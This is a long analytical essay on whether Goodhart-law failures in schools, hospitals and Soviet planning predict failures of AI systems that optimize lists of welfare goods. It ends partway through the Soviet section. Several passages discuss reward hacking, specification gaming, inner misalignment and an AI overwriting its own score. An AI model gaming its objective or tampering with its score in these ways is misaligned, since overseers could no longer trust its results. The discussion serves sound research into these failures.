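# Do Goodhart failures in institutions predict failures of AI systems that optimize objective lists of welfare goods?

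## What are objective lists, and what would it mean to optimize one?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone sets out to raise it. A school whose funding depends on test scores can raise the scores without teaching students more. The law is named after an economist who wrote about monetary policy, and researchers have since described many similar failures in hospitals, police forces and universities. AI researchers call their version reward hacking, which is when an AI system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want.

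In the philosophy of welfare, an objective list is a list of things that are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them, such as health, knowledge and friendship. Researchers have begun to propose lists of roughly this kind as a standard for AI systems, and sometimes as the thing the systems should maximize. Whether this would go wrong the way test scores did depends on what caused the institutional failures. Institutions work through people with interests of their own. In economists' terms, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may care more about a good number than a good result. If that conflict caused the failures, the record of schools and hospitals may be a poor guide to a single AI system with no career to protect. The record is much more worrying if the failures came from the measures themselves.

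### Lists, pleasures and desires

Theories of welfare are usually divided into the three kinds that Parfit (1984) described in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists hold that what is best for a person is whatever makes their life happiest. Desire theorists hold that it is whatever best fulfils the person's desires over their whole life. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty.

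The theories often agree about cases and disagree about reasons. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while a list theorist thinks its badness is the reason they don't want it. Parfit showed how the theories can also disagree about a case, using an example from the philosopher John Rawls. A man wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns, even though he knows he could do great and useful mathematics instead. A desire theorist may have to accept that counting grass is the better life for him, while a list theorist can say that he is missing something.

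One example of an objective list comes from Fletcher's (2013) *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, which lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. A standard objection is that any such list is arbitrary. Fletcher replied that hedonists cannot explain why pleasure is good for people either, since every explanation stops somewhere. This is a fair philosophical reply, but it does not help an engineer choose a list. Another standard objection is that a list could count someone's life as good even if they feel no enthusiasm for it. Fletcher replied that every good on his list involves a favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection, for example, and achievement requires an aim. He added that a list of what is good for people does not by itself justify forcing those goods on them.

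### From welfare to a number

Before a machine can optimize an objective list, someone has to choose the goods, such as friendship and health, find an observable quantity to stand for each one, and combine the quantities into a single score. The goal is what the designer wants, and the measure is the observable quantity that stands for it. A measure becomes a target when someone earns a reward for raising it or builds a system to raise it.

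Friendship is easier to choose for an objective list than health. Fletcher lists friendship, and Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, includes loving relationships among his examples, along with meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Neither lists health, though Shea notes that philosophers in the natural-law tradition usually include life and health among the basic goods. A system built on Fletcher's six items would therefore protect a person's health only as a means to those items.

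Fletcher proposed testing for omissions by imagining two people who have the same amount of every good on the list, then giving one of them the candidate good. If that person now seems better off, the candidate probably belongs on the list. Fletcher called the evidence from such tests defeasible, and health illustrates why. Most of the ways illness makes a life worse also take away pleasure or achievement, so it takes some effort to imagine the two people staying equal in those goods. He also warned against counting a good twice. For example, knowledge may not need its own entry if the cases where it benefits people are really cases of achievement or virtue. Duplication matters more when the entries are summed than when they are only listed in an article, because the sum gives extra weight to whatever appears twice.

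The next step is to measure the goods on the list. We could measure friendship by contacts per week, the number of times a person meets or talks with friends, and health by life-years. Both measures are plausible, since people with close friends usually see them more often and healthy people usually live longer. But a count of contacts omits affection, which Fletcher treated as part of friendship, so a dutiful phone call adds as much as a long evening with an old friend. Similarly, a plain count of life-years treats a year of constant pain the same as a year of vigour.

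For some measures, it is unclear whether a rise is good or bad. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing*, a proposal for judging AI by its effect on human welfare, that a rise in sickness absence or in the use of support services may mean that people are doing worse or that they have better access to help.

The last step is to combine. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

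score = (weight on friendship × contacts per week) + (weight on health × expected life-years)

Suppose a woman has 5 contacts a week and 40 expected years ahead of her. Moving to a lively, polluted city would give her 10 more contacts a week but shorten her life expectancy by 5 years. If the weights on contacts and health are both 1, the move raises her score from 45 to 50. With the same goods and measures but a weight of 3 on health, the move lowers her score from 125 to 120, and the advice reverses.

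Fletcher deliberately made no claim about the relative importance of his six items. He left open whether they contribute equally, and whether a good life is impossible without some of them. Anyone who adds the items into a single score takes a position on both questions. There may also be no correct way to weight the items. Some natural-law theorists, in Shea's account, hold that the basic goods are incommensurable in a sense that rules out any measurement or comparison of their value, which would make any set of weights a mistake, even equal ones.

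Parfit also objected to judging a life by adding up its goods. He imagined a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality and an indefinitely long life in which each day is barely worth living. If we only add up whatever is good for a person, enough of those days will outweigh the fifty years, yet Parfit did not believe that the long life was better. He was arguing against theories that add up fulfilled desires, but the same objection applies to a score that keeps rising with every year of life.

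He also suggested that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge that someone doesn't want might be worth little, as might pleasure in something worthless, while wanting and enjoying real knowledge is worth a great deal. A weighted sum counts each part separately, but other formulas don't. If one good scores 10 and another 0, their ordinary average is 5, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0. Better data will not settle which formula is right, because that is a question about welfare.

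### Goodhart's law and its points of entry

Goodhart's law has several wordings, which differ in ways that matter here. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about British attempts to control the money supply. He warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when the authorities lean on it to control something. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that heavier use of a quantitative social indicator in making decisions exposes it to greater "corruption pressures". He added that the indicator then becomes more likely to distort whatever it was supposed to track. The commonly quoted short form comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

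Strathern's version is the most memorable, but read literally it is too strong, because many targets still measure something. Goodhart described only a tendency. Only Campbell mentions corruption, which suggests people manipulating the numbers, whereas Goodhart's statement can be true even if nobody cheats.

All three wordings presuppose a gap between the measure and the goal. A Goodhart failure occurs when optimizing a measure weakens or reverses its relation to the goal, which cannot happen if the two are the same. Suppose a list held exactly the right goods, with a correct account of how much each is worth relative to the others, and a system could act on friendship and health directly, without relying on call logs or mortality tables. Any outcome that ranked higher on the target would then be better for people, however hard the system searched. People might still object to having a machine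 improve their lives uninvited, and they might be right, but their objection would be about authority and consent, not Goodhart's law.

No person or machine has that kind of access to friendship, but the idealized case shows where any failure must come from. Either someone chose the wrong goods, a measure departs from its good, the formula combines the measures wrongly, or the system has learned to do something other than what the formula describes. What pushes a system toward these failures is a separate question. It could be self-interested people gaming the measures, or simply the selection of whatever scores highest.

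### How a learned optimizer comes by its behaviour

The last of those entry points needs explaining because "the AI's objective" can mean several things. A learned optimizer is an AI system whose behaviour was shaped by training to score well and which can search for ways to do so. Engineers do not write that behaviour line by line. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable.

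That produces a good predictor of text but not yet a useful assistant, so the developers train the model further. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, a procedure scores the results, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs, or from people who compare pairs of answers. Often the people's comparisons are used to train a second model, which predicts the answer they would prefer and scores the results accordingly. In a method called constitutional AI, the model criticizes its own drafts against written principles, and the criticisms help produce material for further training.

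Developers use the written objective to choose a score, and training on that score shapes the model's behaviour in the situations that training includes. Nobody installs the objective itself in the network. Suppose a developer writes "help people sustain their friendships" and scores a model by the contacts per week that its users' phones record. In training, the model raises this count mostly by suggesting a call to an old friend. It may have learned to strengthen friendships, to get calls logged, or simply to recommend phoning people. All three would earn the same score, so training does not select between them. They would lead to different behaviour later, perhaps when a user has quarrelled with a friend and needs a quiet week, or when the model gains access to the phone and can place calls itself.

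In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe the problem of inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment means specifying the right objective. Even if developers specified a perfect welfare formula, the model might learn a different internal objective that merely correlates with it during training, which would be a failure of inner alignment.

### How close present practice comes

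Ruan and colleagues come closest to proposing that AI optimize an objective list. In August 2026 they proposed six domains of well-being (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary) as success criteria for AI. This is not a pure objective list, because the indicators include self-rated happiness and life satisfaction. They give each domain a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the weighted results into a flourishing score, F.

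For their measuring step, Ruan and colleagues start from survey questions developed by the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which ask people how their lives are going. Because surveys are expensive and slow, the researchers want to add proxy indicators that organisations can track in real time, such as healthcare records and workforce data. These proxies are faster to collect than survey answers, but most of them are further from what people care about.

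The paper presents the framework "not as a ready-made universal reward function" and acknowledges that nobody has calibrated its weights or tested all of it in a field trial. But it also proposes "embedding flourishing directly into AI objective functions" and gives the formula R = αΠ + βF. Here R is what the AI system would maximize, Π is a conventional aim such as profit or engagement, F is flourishing, and α and β set the balance between the two. The paper proposes that β approach 1 in a future of abundance created by artificial general intelligence. The caution and the formula are compatible if the formula describes a long-term goal, and the paper adds safeguards against hiding a loss in one domain behind gains in another. An engineer who implemented the formula without those safeguards would still be optimizing a welfare number.

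Ruan and colleagues cite a cruder existing measure, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It scored 28 models on seven dimensions, including relationships, character and faith, and combined the results into a single number with a geometric mean. It grades the models' written answers to questions and does not measure whether anyone's friendships improve afterwards.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want flourishing to be a technical target, and they draw on several theories of welfare. They include close relationships and character, which would fit on an objective list, and life satisfaction, which is closer to hedonism. Their insistence that users decide for themselves what the system should pursue is closer to a desire theory. They warn against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximize, mainly because such systems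 could become paternalistic.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document describing how its models should behave, is even less like a score. The revision of October 29, 2026 bases its guidance on five values, which have no units or weights. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about what they do, help people choose for themselves, and act with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the purpose is to help models use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected and work they can rely on.

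The document leans away from an objective-list view of welfare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. This resembles a desire theory with room for reflection, and it would give little authority to a list theorist's claim that something is good for the user whether or not the user wants it.

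Guidance written in prose still has to be trained into a model. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the revised Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. If those methods rely on people or models to grade how well an answer shows care, training turns the grade from a measure into a target.

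## How do measures fail when they become targets?

The owner of a tutoring service wants pupils to learn and measures their learning with a yearly test. Once the owner pays for high scores, or runs the service to raise them, the scores can stop reflecting what pupils have learned. This example can illustrate four ways that happens: gaming, selection, misspecification and extremal divergence.

### One tutoring service, four failures

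Gaming occurs when an agent with interests of its own raises the measure without serving the goal. In a crude example, some tutors who earn a bonus for good results correct their pupils' answer sheets before handing them in, which raises scores without improving learning. Some real teachers have done this. Gaming need not involve lying. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity markets that set prices by known criteria. The owner of a power plant can schedule maintenance to move those prices in its own favour, as the energy company Enron did legally.

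Suppose instead that every tutor is honest, and the owner gives a prize to the highest-scoring of a hundred classes. All the classes have learned the same amount, worth 60 points, but lucky guesses and bad nights' sleep move each class's score up or down, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the luck follows a bell curve, the best class will typically score about 72. If the owner promotes the winning tutor and expects another 72 next year, the result will probably be closer to 60. This happens because selection by score favours whatever inflates the score, which in this case is luck.

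Selection can also work by copying. Suppose the service has many centres, and in one out of five the tutors teach from past test papers because they think it is good teaching. Familiarity with the format adds 8 points to a centre's average score but teaches the pupils nothing else. Each year the owner closes the lowest-scoring centres and opens copies of the highest-scoring ones. After enough years almost every centre uses past papers, and the overall average has risen by about 6 points from this cause alone. Nobody tried to inflate the scores, and the owner may not know what the successful centres have in common. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) discusses failures of this kind in nature as well as in organisations.

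In the next version, the target itself is wrong because the test omits writing. This error is called misspecification. The owner sets the timetable to raise scores, so an hour a week moves from essays to arithmetic. Suppose that hour adds 4 points to the test but reduces the pupils' writing skill by an amount the owner would value at 6 points. The pupils then lose 2 points' worth of learning for every hour moved, starting with the first.

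Omission is only one such error. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates others with road traffic. A city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions might give emissions too little weight. It might track average speed instead of commuting time. Or it might monitor speeds only on highways and so push congestion onto local streets. A designer can also reward a means as if it were an end. In the simple model of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for reaching an intermediate state can make it optimal to stay there and never reach the goal. Similarly, a tutoring service that earned a little for every lesson attended might do best by never letting a pupil finish.

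In the last version, the service has honest tutors and a test that covers every subject with the right weights, and luck doesn't affect the scores. The owner can still choose how many hours a day, h, the pupils spend on drill. Drill raises the score by 5h points and learning by 10h − h² points. The first hour adds 9 points of learning, the fifth adds only 1, and each hour after that reduces learning, because tired pupils memorize answers and lose track of the methods.

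| Hours of drill a day | Rise in score | Rise in learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 40 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 |

At ten hours of drill, the pupils get their best scores ever but have learned no more than if they had never drilled. This is extremal divergence, in which a measure that tracks the goal in the ordinary range stops tracking it at extreme values. It is hard to predict because an owner who compared centres that drill for between one and four hours would find that more drill goes with both higher scores and more learning, and would have no reason to distrust the test.

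### Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy

AI researchers often sort such failures using a taxonomy that Scott Garrabrant proposed in a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant 2018) develops it in more detail. It calls whoever chooses a measure and acts on it the "regulator", and distinguishes four types of failure.

The regressional type arises because a measure equals the goal plus noise, so a very high score usually contains a lot of noise. Garrabrant's example is choosing basketball players by height. Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3". In the extremal type, extreme scores come from unusual conditions in which the measure no longer has its usual relationship to the goal. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. The causal type occurs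 when the regulator changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, like someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial type, another agent with different goals causes the failure; for example, aspiring players might lie about their height.

Three of the tutoring failures fit this scheme fairly well. The altered answers are adversarial, the lucky class is regressional and the excessive drill is extremal. The spread of past papers has no separate type, but Manheim and Garrabrant mention in a footnote that selection pressure can be evolutionary, with each generation descending from the states selected in the previous one.

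Misspecification has no single counterpart. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type in two. The first is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers allowed for. The second is "model insufficiency", in which a simplified model was accurate enough until someone optimized it. Manheim describes this as a model that omits factors which dominate the system's behaviour after optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) likewise treats a proxy that ignores relevant features as an extremal failure. A good left out of the target therefore counts as extremal in this scheme. That classification fits the missing essays badly, because the harm there begins with the first hour.

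Other misspecifications, especially those that reward a means, look more like the causal type, but the match is only partial. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim reserves "causal" for cases where the regulator's own action changes how the system works. For example, if farmers kill the birds that eat their crops, and the birds were also eating other pests, the killing changes the system the farmers thought they understood. A regulator who only holds a false belief about causes ends up with a regressional or extremal failure. A badly chosen target therefore counts as a causal failure only if its designer's actions change how the system works.

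Manheim and Garrabrant define the adversarial type, unlike the others, by who acts. In their example, a teacher changes pupils' grades. This is a causal failure, which they call "metric manipulation", if the teacher is the regulator, and an adversarial failure if the teacher works for the regulator. No one could tell the two cases apart by statistical analysis of the grades. The same ambiguity would arise with an AI system that overwrote its own score. The failure would be causal if the system were simply the designer's instrument and adversarial if it had goals of its own.

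The vocabulary has also drifted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) applies that phrase to any behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This requires no self-interest, so the ten hours of drill are gaming even if everyone involved means well. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "regressional" for a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, as when an AI system told to make software fast eventually produces code that is fast but impossible to maintain. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call this example extremal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as any failure of the proxy to rank outcomes as the true objective would, which is so broad that a single careless marker could make a test misspecified.

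### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, itself a forum post, is the fullest published criticism of the taxonomy. It argues that the "adversarial" type is too broad because there are many ways to give an agent bad incentives. A tax rate that jumps when income crosses a threshold creates odd incentives for people near the threshold, while a bonus for reported earnings may lead executives to falsify the reports, and the two problems would need quite different remedies. The post also objects that the taxonomy defines some types statistically but the adversarial type in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap. It concludes, however, that this may be the best anyone can do.

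Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had always considered the adversarial type less clear than the others. He added that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This seems right, and it explains why the adversarial type is so broad. It describes why someone optimized the measure, whereas the other types describe why optimizing it went wrong.

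The post's other main objection is that "regressional" failures aren't what Goodhart was talking about. If seven-foot players really are better on average than shorter ones, height is as good a guide at the top of the range as anywhere else. It was already imperfect, and using it to choose players has not made it worse. The post would reserve Goodhart's name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

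The history mostly supports the critic. In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains that in the early 1970s each central bank targeted the measure of money that had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen seemed to have failed the most. He calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also connects it to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes. He notes that a target gives the people under control a reason to meet it, and that the authorities have a reason to cheat too, because they can overlook manipulation and claim a success.

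Goodhart takes the same view in later work. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who uses unmanipulated data to build a prediction formula, then publishes the formula. People who want a favourable prediction then spend money or effort to alter the characteristics the formula uses, and they alter a characteristic more when the formula gives it more weight. Gaming is the only source of failure in this model. Garrabrant also calls the adversarial type the primary mechanism behind the original law.

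The lucky class is therefore a borderline Goodhart failure at best, because its score was already poor evidence of good teaching before the prize existed and the prize did not weaken it further. The spread of past papers is a stronger case, because it leads ordinary centres to score 68, which used to indicate an unusually good centre. Both belong in the sorting whether or not they count as Goodhart failures, since neither requires a selfish tutor and either could therefore occur in a system without tutors.

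Mateusz, in *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a tidier alternative to the taxonomy by tracing every Goodhart failure to a mistake about cause and effect. The person acting may be wrong about which things affect which, about the shape of an effect, or about the role of chance. Excessive drill, for example, is a mistake about the shape of an effect. Adversaries are a special case of the world differing between the time of learning and the time of action. This account leaves out motives, which matter when comparing schools with AI systems.

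### Four removal tests

A more direct way to find what a failure depended on is to remove one factor and check whether the failure still occurs. If it doesn't, that factor was necessary. Each of the four mechanisms has a test of this kind.

If the tutors and the test stayed the same but every tutor were loyal, with no private stake in the score, the altered answers would stop. The lucky class would still win. Past papers would still spread, because the tutors who used them were already honest. Loyal tutors would also follow the owner's timetable, so they would teach the extra arithmetic and supervise ten hours of drill.

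A loyal tutor who noticed that the pupils could no longer write, and who was free to act on it, might teach essays anyway. That would cure a misspecification, but through knowledge and discretion as well as loyalty. When applying the test, we have to keep the workers' knowledge and freedom the same, or we will attribute to loyalty what is due to good judgment.

**Removing measurement error** can take more than retesting. If the owner retests the hundred classes until the luck averages out, they all score 60 and there is no winner to promote. But dishonest tutors can alter the new answer sheets too, and drill still adds 5 points an hour. Centres with past papers also keep their 8-point advantage, because it is a steady error rather than luck. To remove that error, the owner has to set questions in a format that no centre has practised. The centres with past papers then lose their advantage,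 so other centres have no reason to copy them.

Adding an essay paper to the test, at the right weight, completes the target. Moving an hour to arithmetic then gains 4 points but loses 6, so the owner leaves the timetable alone. The essay paper won't stop cheating or remove the effect of luck, and the centres that teach from past papers will hand out past essay questions too.

Adding a missing subject to the test won't help with the drill, since that test already covered every subject. Extremal divergence is, in a sense, just misspecification that nobody has noticed yet, because a score that followed learning exactly, all the way up to ten hours, would have fixed the drill problem as well. But a missing subject and excessive drill call for different action. An owner can find a missing subject by thinking about what children ought to learn, whereas the fault in the drill case does not show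 up at ordinary levels of drill. She can avoid the harm without ever finding the fault if she stops increasing the drill early enough.

**Lowering the pressure** tests whether the same activity does good when there is less of it. With drill limited to five hours, the score rises by 25 instead of 50, but learning reaches its peak, and four hours of drill do more good than none. Altering four answers instead of forty still teaches nobody anything, and moving half as much time away from essays does half as much harm. Awarding the prize among ten classes instead of a hundred lowers the typical winning score from about 72 to about 68, of which 8 points are still luck. A smaller bonus might well stop the cheating, but it would do so by weakening the tutors' motive, so it is a version of the loyalty test.

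The shape of a failure can sometimes indicate its cause without a direct test. Gao and colleagues optimized a language model's answers against an imperfect scoring model and found that true quality rose at first and then fell. If the only problem had been ordinary bell-curve noise, true quality would have kept rising with the score. They concluded that there was another cause, which they expect was mainly extremal divergence. This inference depends on the kind of noise, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with heavy enough tails can by themselves make the highest scorers worse.

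### Failures that need two mechanisms

Some failures can be prevented by removing any one of several causes. Suppose the tutoring test omits writing. The first two hours of drill fill time that pupils would otherwise spend waiting for a lift home, but every later hour replaces time spent on essays. The owner could prevent the damage by adding an essay paper to the test or by stopping the drill at two hours, because the damage requires both the omission and the pressure.

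Pan and colleagues found a case like this in a traffic simulation. They trained neural networks of different sizes to control a car joining a highway among simulated human drivers, and rewarded high average speed although they wanted short commutes. The smaller networks merged the car and slowed the other traffic slightly. The larger ones raised the average speed by stopping the car on the ramp, which kept the highway clear but left the car's passengers stuck. Either a reward based on commuting time or a smaller network would have prevented this. The researchers tried nine faulty rewards in all, across traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. True performance dropped under five of them, so an error in the target is not always enough to cause a failure.

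The tests can also miss a cause. Suppose one class's tutor alters answers, another class is extremely lucky, and both outscore the class that learned most. Removing only the cheating gives the lucky class the prize, while removing only the luck gives it to the cheating tutor's class. The wrong class wins either way, so neither cheating nor luck appears to have been necessary for the failure. The owner would have to remove both to see that they mattered.

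The combination most relevant to institutions is gaming with misspecification. Tutors paid by exam score may know that writing matters and still stop teaching it. Loyal tutors with the same freedom would have kept teaching it, and so would selfish tutors if the exam had included an essay. Gaming usually occurs with misspecification, because a selfish agent needs a gap between the measure and the goal to exploit. So even if loyal staff would have prevented a failure in a school or hospital, an AI system without selfish staff would not necessarily avoid it. The gap may still be there, and a system that searches hard for high scores could find it without any selfish motive.

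## Which institutional failures depended on self-interested subordinates?

Employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output and know that workers would respond to a bonus. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained this by pointing out that most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bonus for the easily measured ones draws effort away from the others. One of their examples was a dispute about paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing because the tests covered only basic skills.

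Their model shows clearly where a subordinate's self-interest enters, so it is a good first case for the loyalty test. The test is whether a failure would still occur if the people involved had no private stake in the score.

### The multitask model

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on skills that the test covers and t₂ hours on skills that it doesn't. The school sees only a score, x, which equals t₁ plus noise, and pays her αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus per point. Her effort has a personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total because she finds both kinds of teaching equally tiring. If she is indifferent to risk, she chooses the hours that maximize αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂).

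An extra hour takes the teacher the same effort whichever skills she teaches, but only hours spent on tested skills earn the bonus, α. She will therefore spend all her time on those skills for any bonus, however small. If α is zero, she has no reason to prefer either kind of teaching, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that she will divide her time as the school asks. They also assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed wage still does some work.

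Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between tested skills (t₁) and other skills (t₂), and the value of her teaching is √t₁ + √t₂, so that each extra hour on a skill is worth less than the one before. An even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. If her pay depends only on the tests, she spends all 10 hours on tested skills, and the value falls by almost 30%, to √10 = 3.16, even though her pupils get the best test scores she can produce.

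A fixed wage has a drawback too, because the teacher may work less. But 5 hours split evenly are also worth 3.16, so she would have to cut her hours by more than half before test pay became better for the pupils. Test pay also does much less damage if she shifts only a little of her time instead of all of it. If she spends 8 hours on tested skills and 2 on the others, the value is still 4.24. Teachers who care about writing regardless of pay might respond to a bonus in roughly this way.

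Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies only when the agent has interests of her own, the principal cannot see her effort, and her tasks compete for that effort. If a school could observe how a teacher divided her hours between tasks, it could require an even split. If the tasks helped each other, for example because pupils who read well are easier to teach to write, a bonus for one could benefit both. If the principal and the agent have the same objective, Holmstrom and Milgrom note, the best outcome requires no incentive pay. They also found that an employer can reduce the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the remaining tasks to another with weak ones.

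A teacher who shared the school's goals exactly and didn't care about the bonus would split her hours evenly. But if the school paid no bonus and instead set her timetable to maximize test scores, she would loyally teach 10 hours of tested skills, and the value would again be 3.16 because the test omits writing.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Some teachers raise scores without teaching the tested skills. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used pupils' question-by-question answers from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated on a multiple-choice test.

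They looked for classes that showed two signs at once. One was a large rise in scores that disappeared the following year, since pupils cannot carry forward knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against those of other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class with middling gains in both years gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class ranked at 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next gets about 1.8. An excellent teacher's class might rank at 0.95 this year and make a middling gain the next, which gives about 1.15.

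The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how closely the pupils' answers matched overall, whether the matches clustered on particular questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

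Suspicious answers and large, short-lived gains can each have an innocent cause. Across most classes the two were only weakly related, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the proportion with such gains rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt projected what that proportion would have been without the steep rise and attributed the excess to cheating. Their estimates ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on where they set the cutoffs, and they concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5%.

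The true figure is probably higher, because the method caught fewer than 60% of the classes in which the researchers themselves had changed six answers for half the pupils. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, it found no cheating. The best evidence came in 2002, when the school system retested 117 classrooms under close supervision (NBER, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, 2003). The classes most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, and lost 16.2 of those points on the retest. Classes with large gains but normal answers lost nothing in reading.

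Teachers also cheated more when incentives were stronger. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who missed minimum scores. Judging by the average across the whole period, about 1% of classes cheated on any given test before these changes. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy by about 0.65. Classes one standard deviation above average, whose schools were at little risk, showed no significant change. In cheating classrooms, teachers were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores did not count in the official results.

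Cheating by teachers is the clearest case for the loyalty test, because nobody would have altered an answer sheet if every teacher had wanted only what the school system wanted. But "self-interested" may be too narrow a description of the teachers who cheated. The promotion policy could make pupils repeat a year but had no direct effect on teachers' pay, so some teachers may have cheated out of sympathy. Jacob and Levitt did not test this. Still, a subordinate whose aims differ from the institution's can falsify a measure without being selfish.

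Even loyal teachers could inflate scores by making sure that no question was left blank. In many classes almost every pupil ended the test with a string of the same letter, which suggests that the teacher had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so this could only raise scores. Jacob and Levitt left it out of their count of cheating partly because a teacher could defend it as good test-taking advice. A teacher who sincerely believed this, or who was following official instructions, would raise scores without teaching anything.

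### Gaming the Soviet plan

The Soviet Union gave its factories production targets for about sixty years. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood used that history to analyse the health targets England introduced in the 2000s. They identified ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortions as well-documented problems of the Soviet system.

Soviet managers had strong reasons to hit their targets exactly. According to Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010), which draws largely on Soviet archives, a factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. Repeated failure could also damage a career.

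A ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's output. Suppose a factory has a plan of 100 tonnes but could make 125 in a good year. If the director makes 125, the next plan may also be 125, and he will then lose his bonus as soon as a machine breaks. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's summary: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled the director's choice as a trade-off between higher rewards now and harder targets later.

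Targets can follow performance without creating a ratchet. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019 and found that firms raised targets after good results, but the successful managers considered their new targets easier to meet than the old ones. The Soviet director had a problem because the planner would use his success to set targets that were harder to meet.

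Threshold effects come from setting the same standard for everyone. Managers below the standard have a reason to improve, but those above it can let performance slip without penalty. Planners could avoid this by giving each factory a target based on its own past output, but that would strengthen the ratchet effect.

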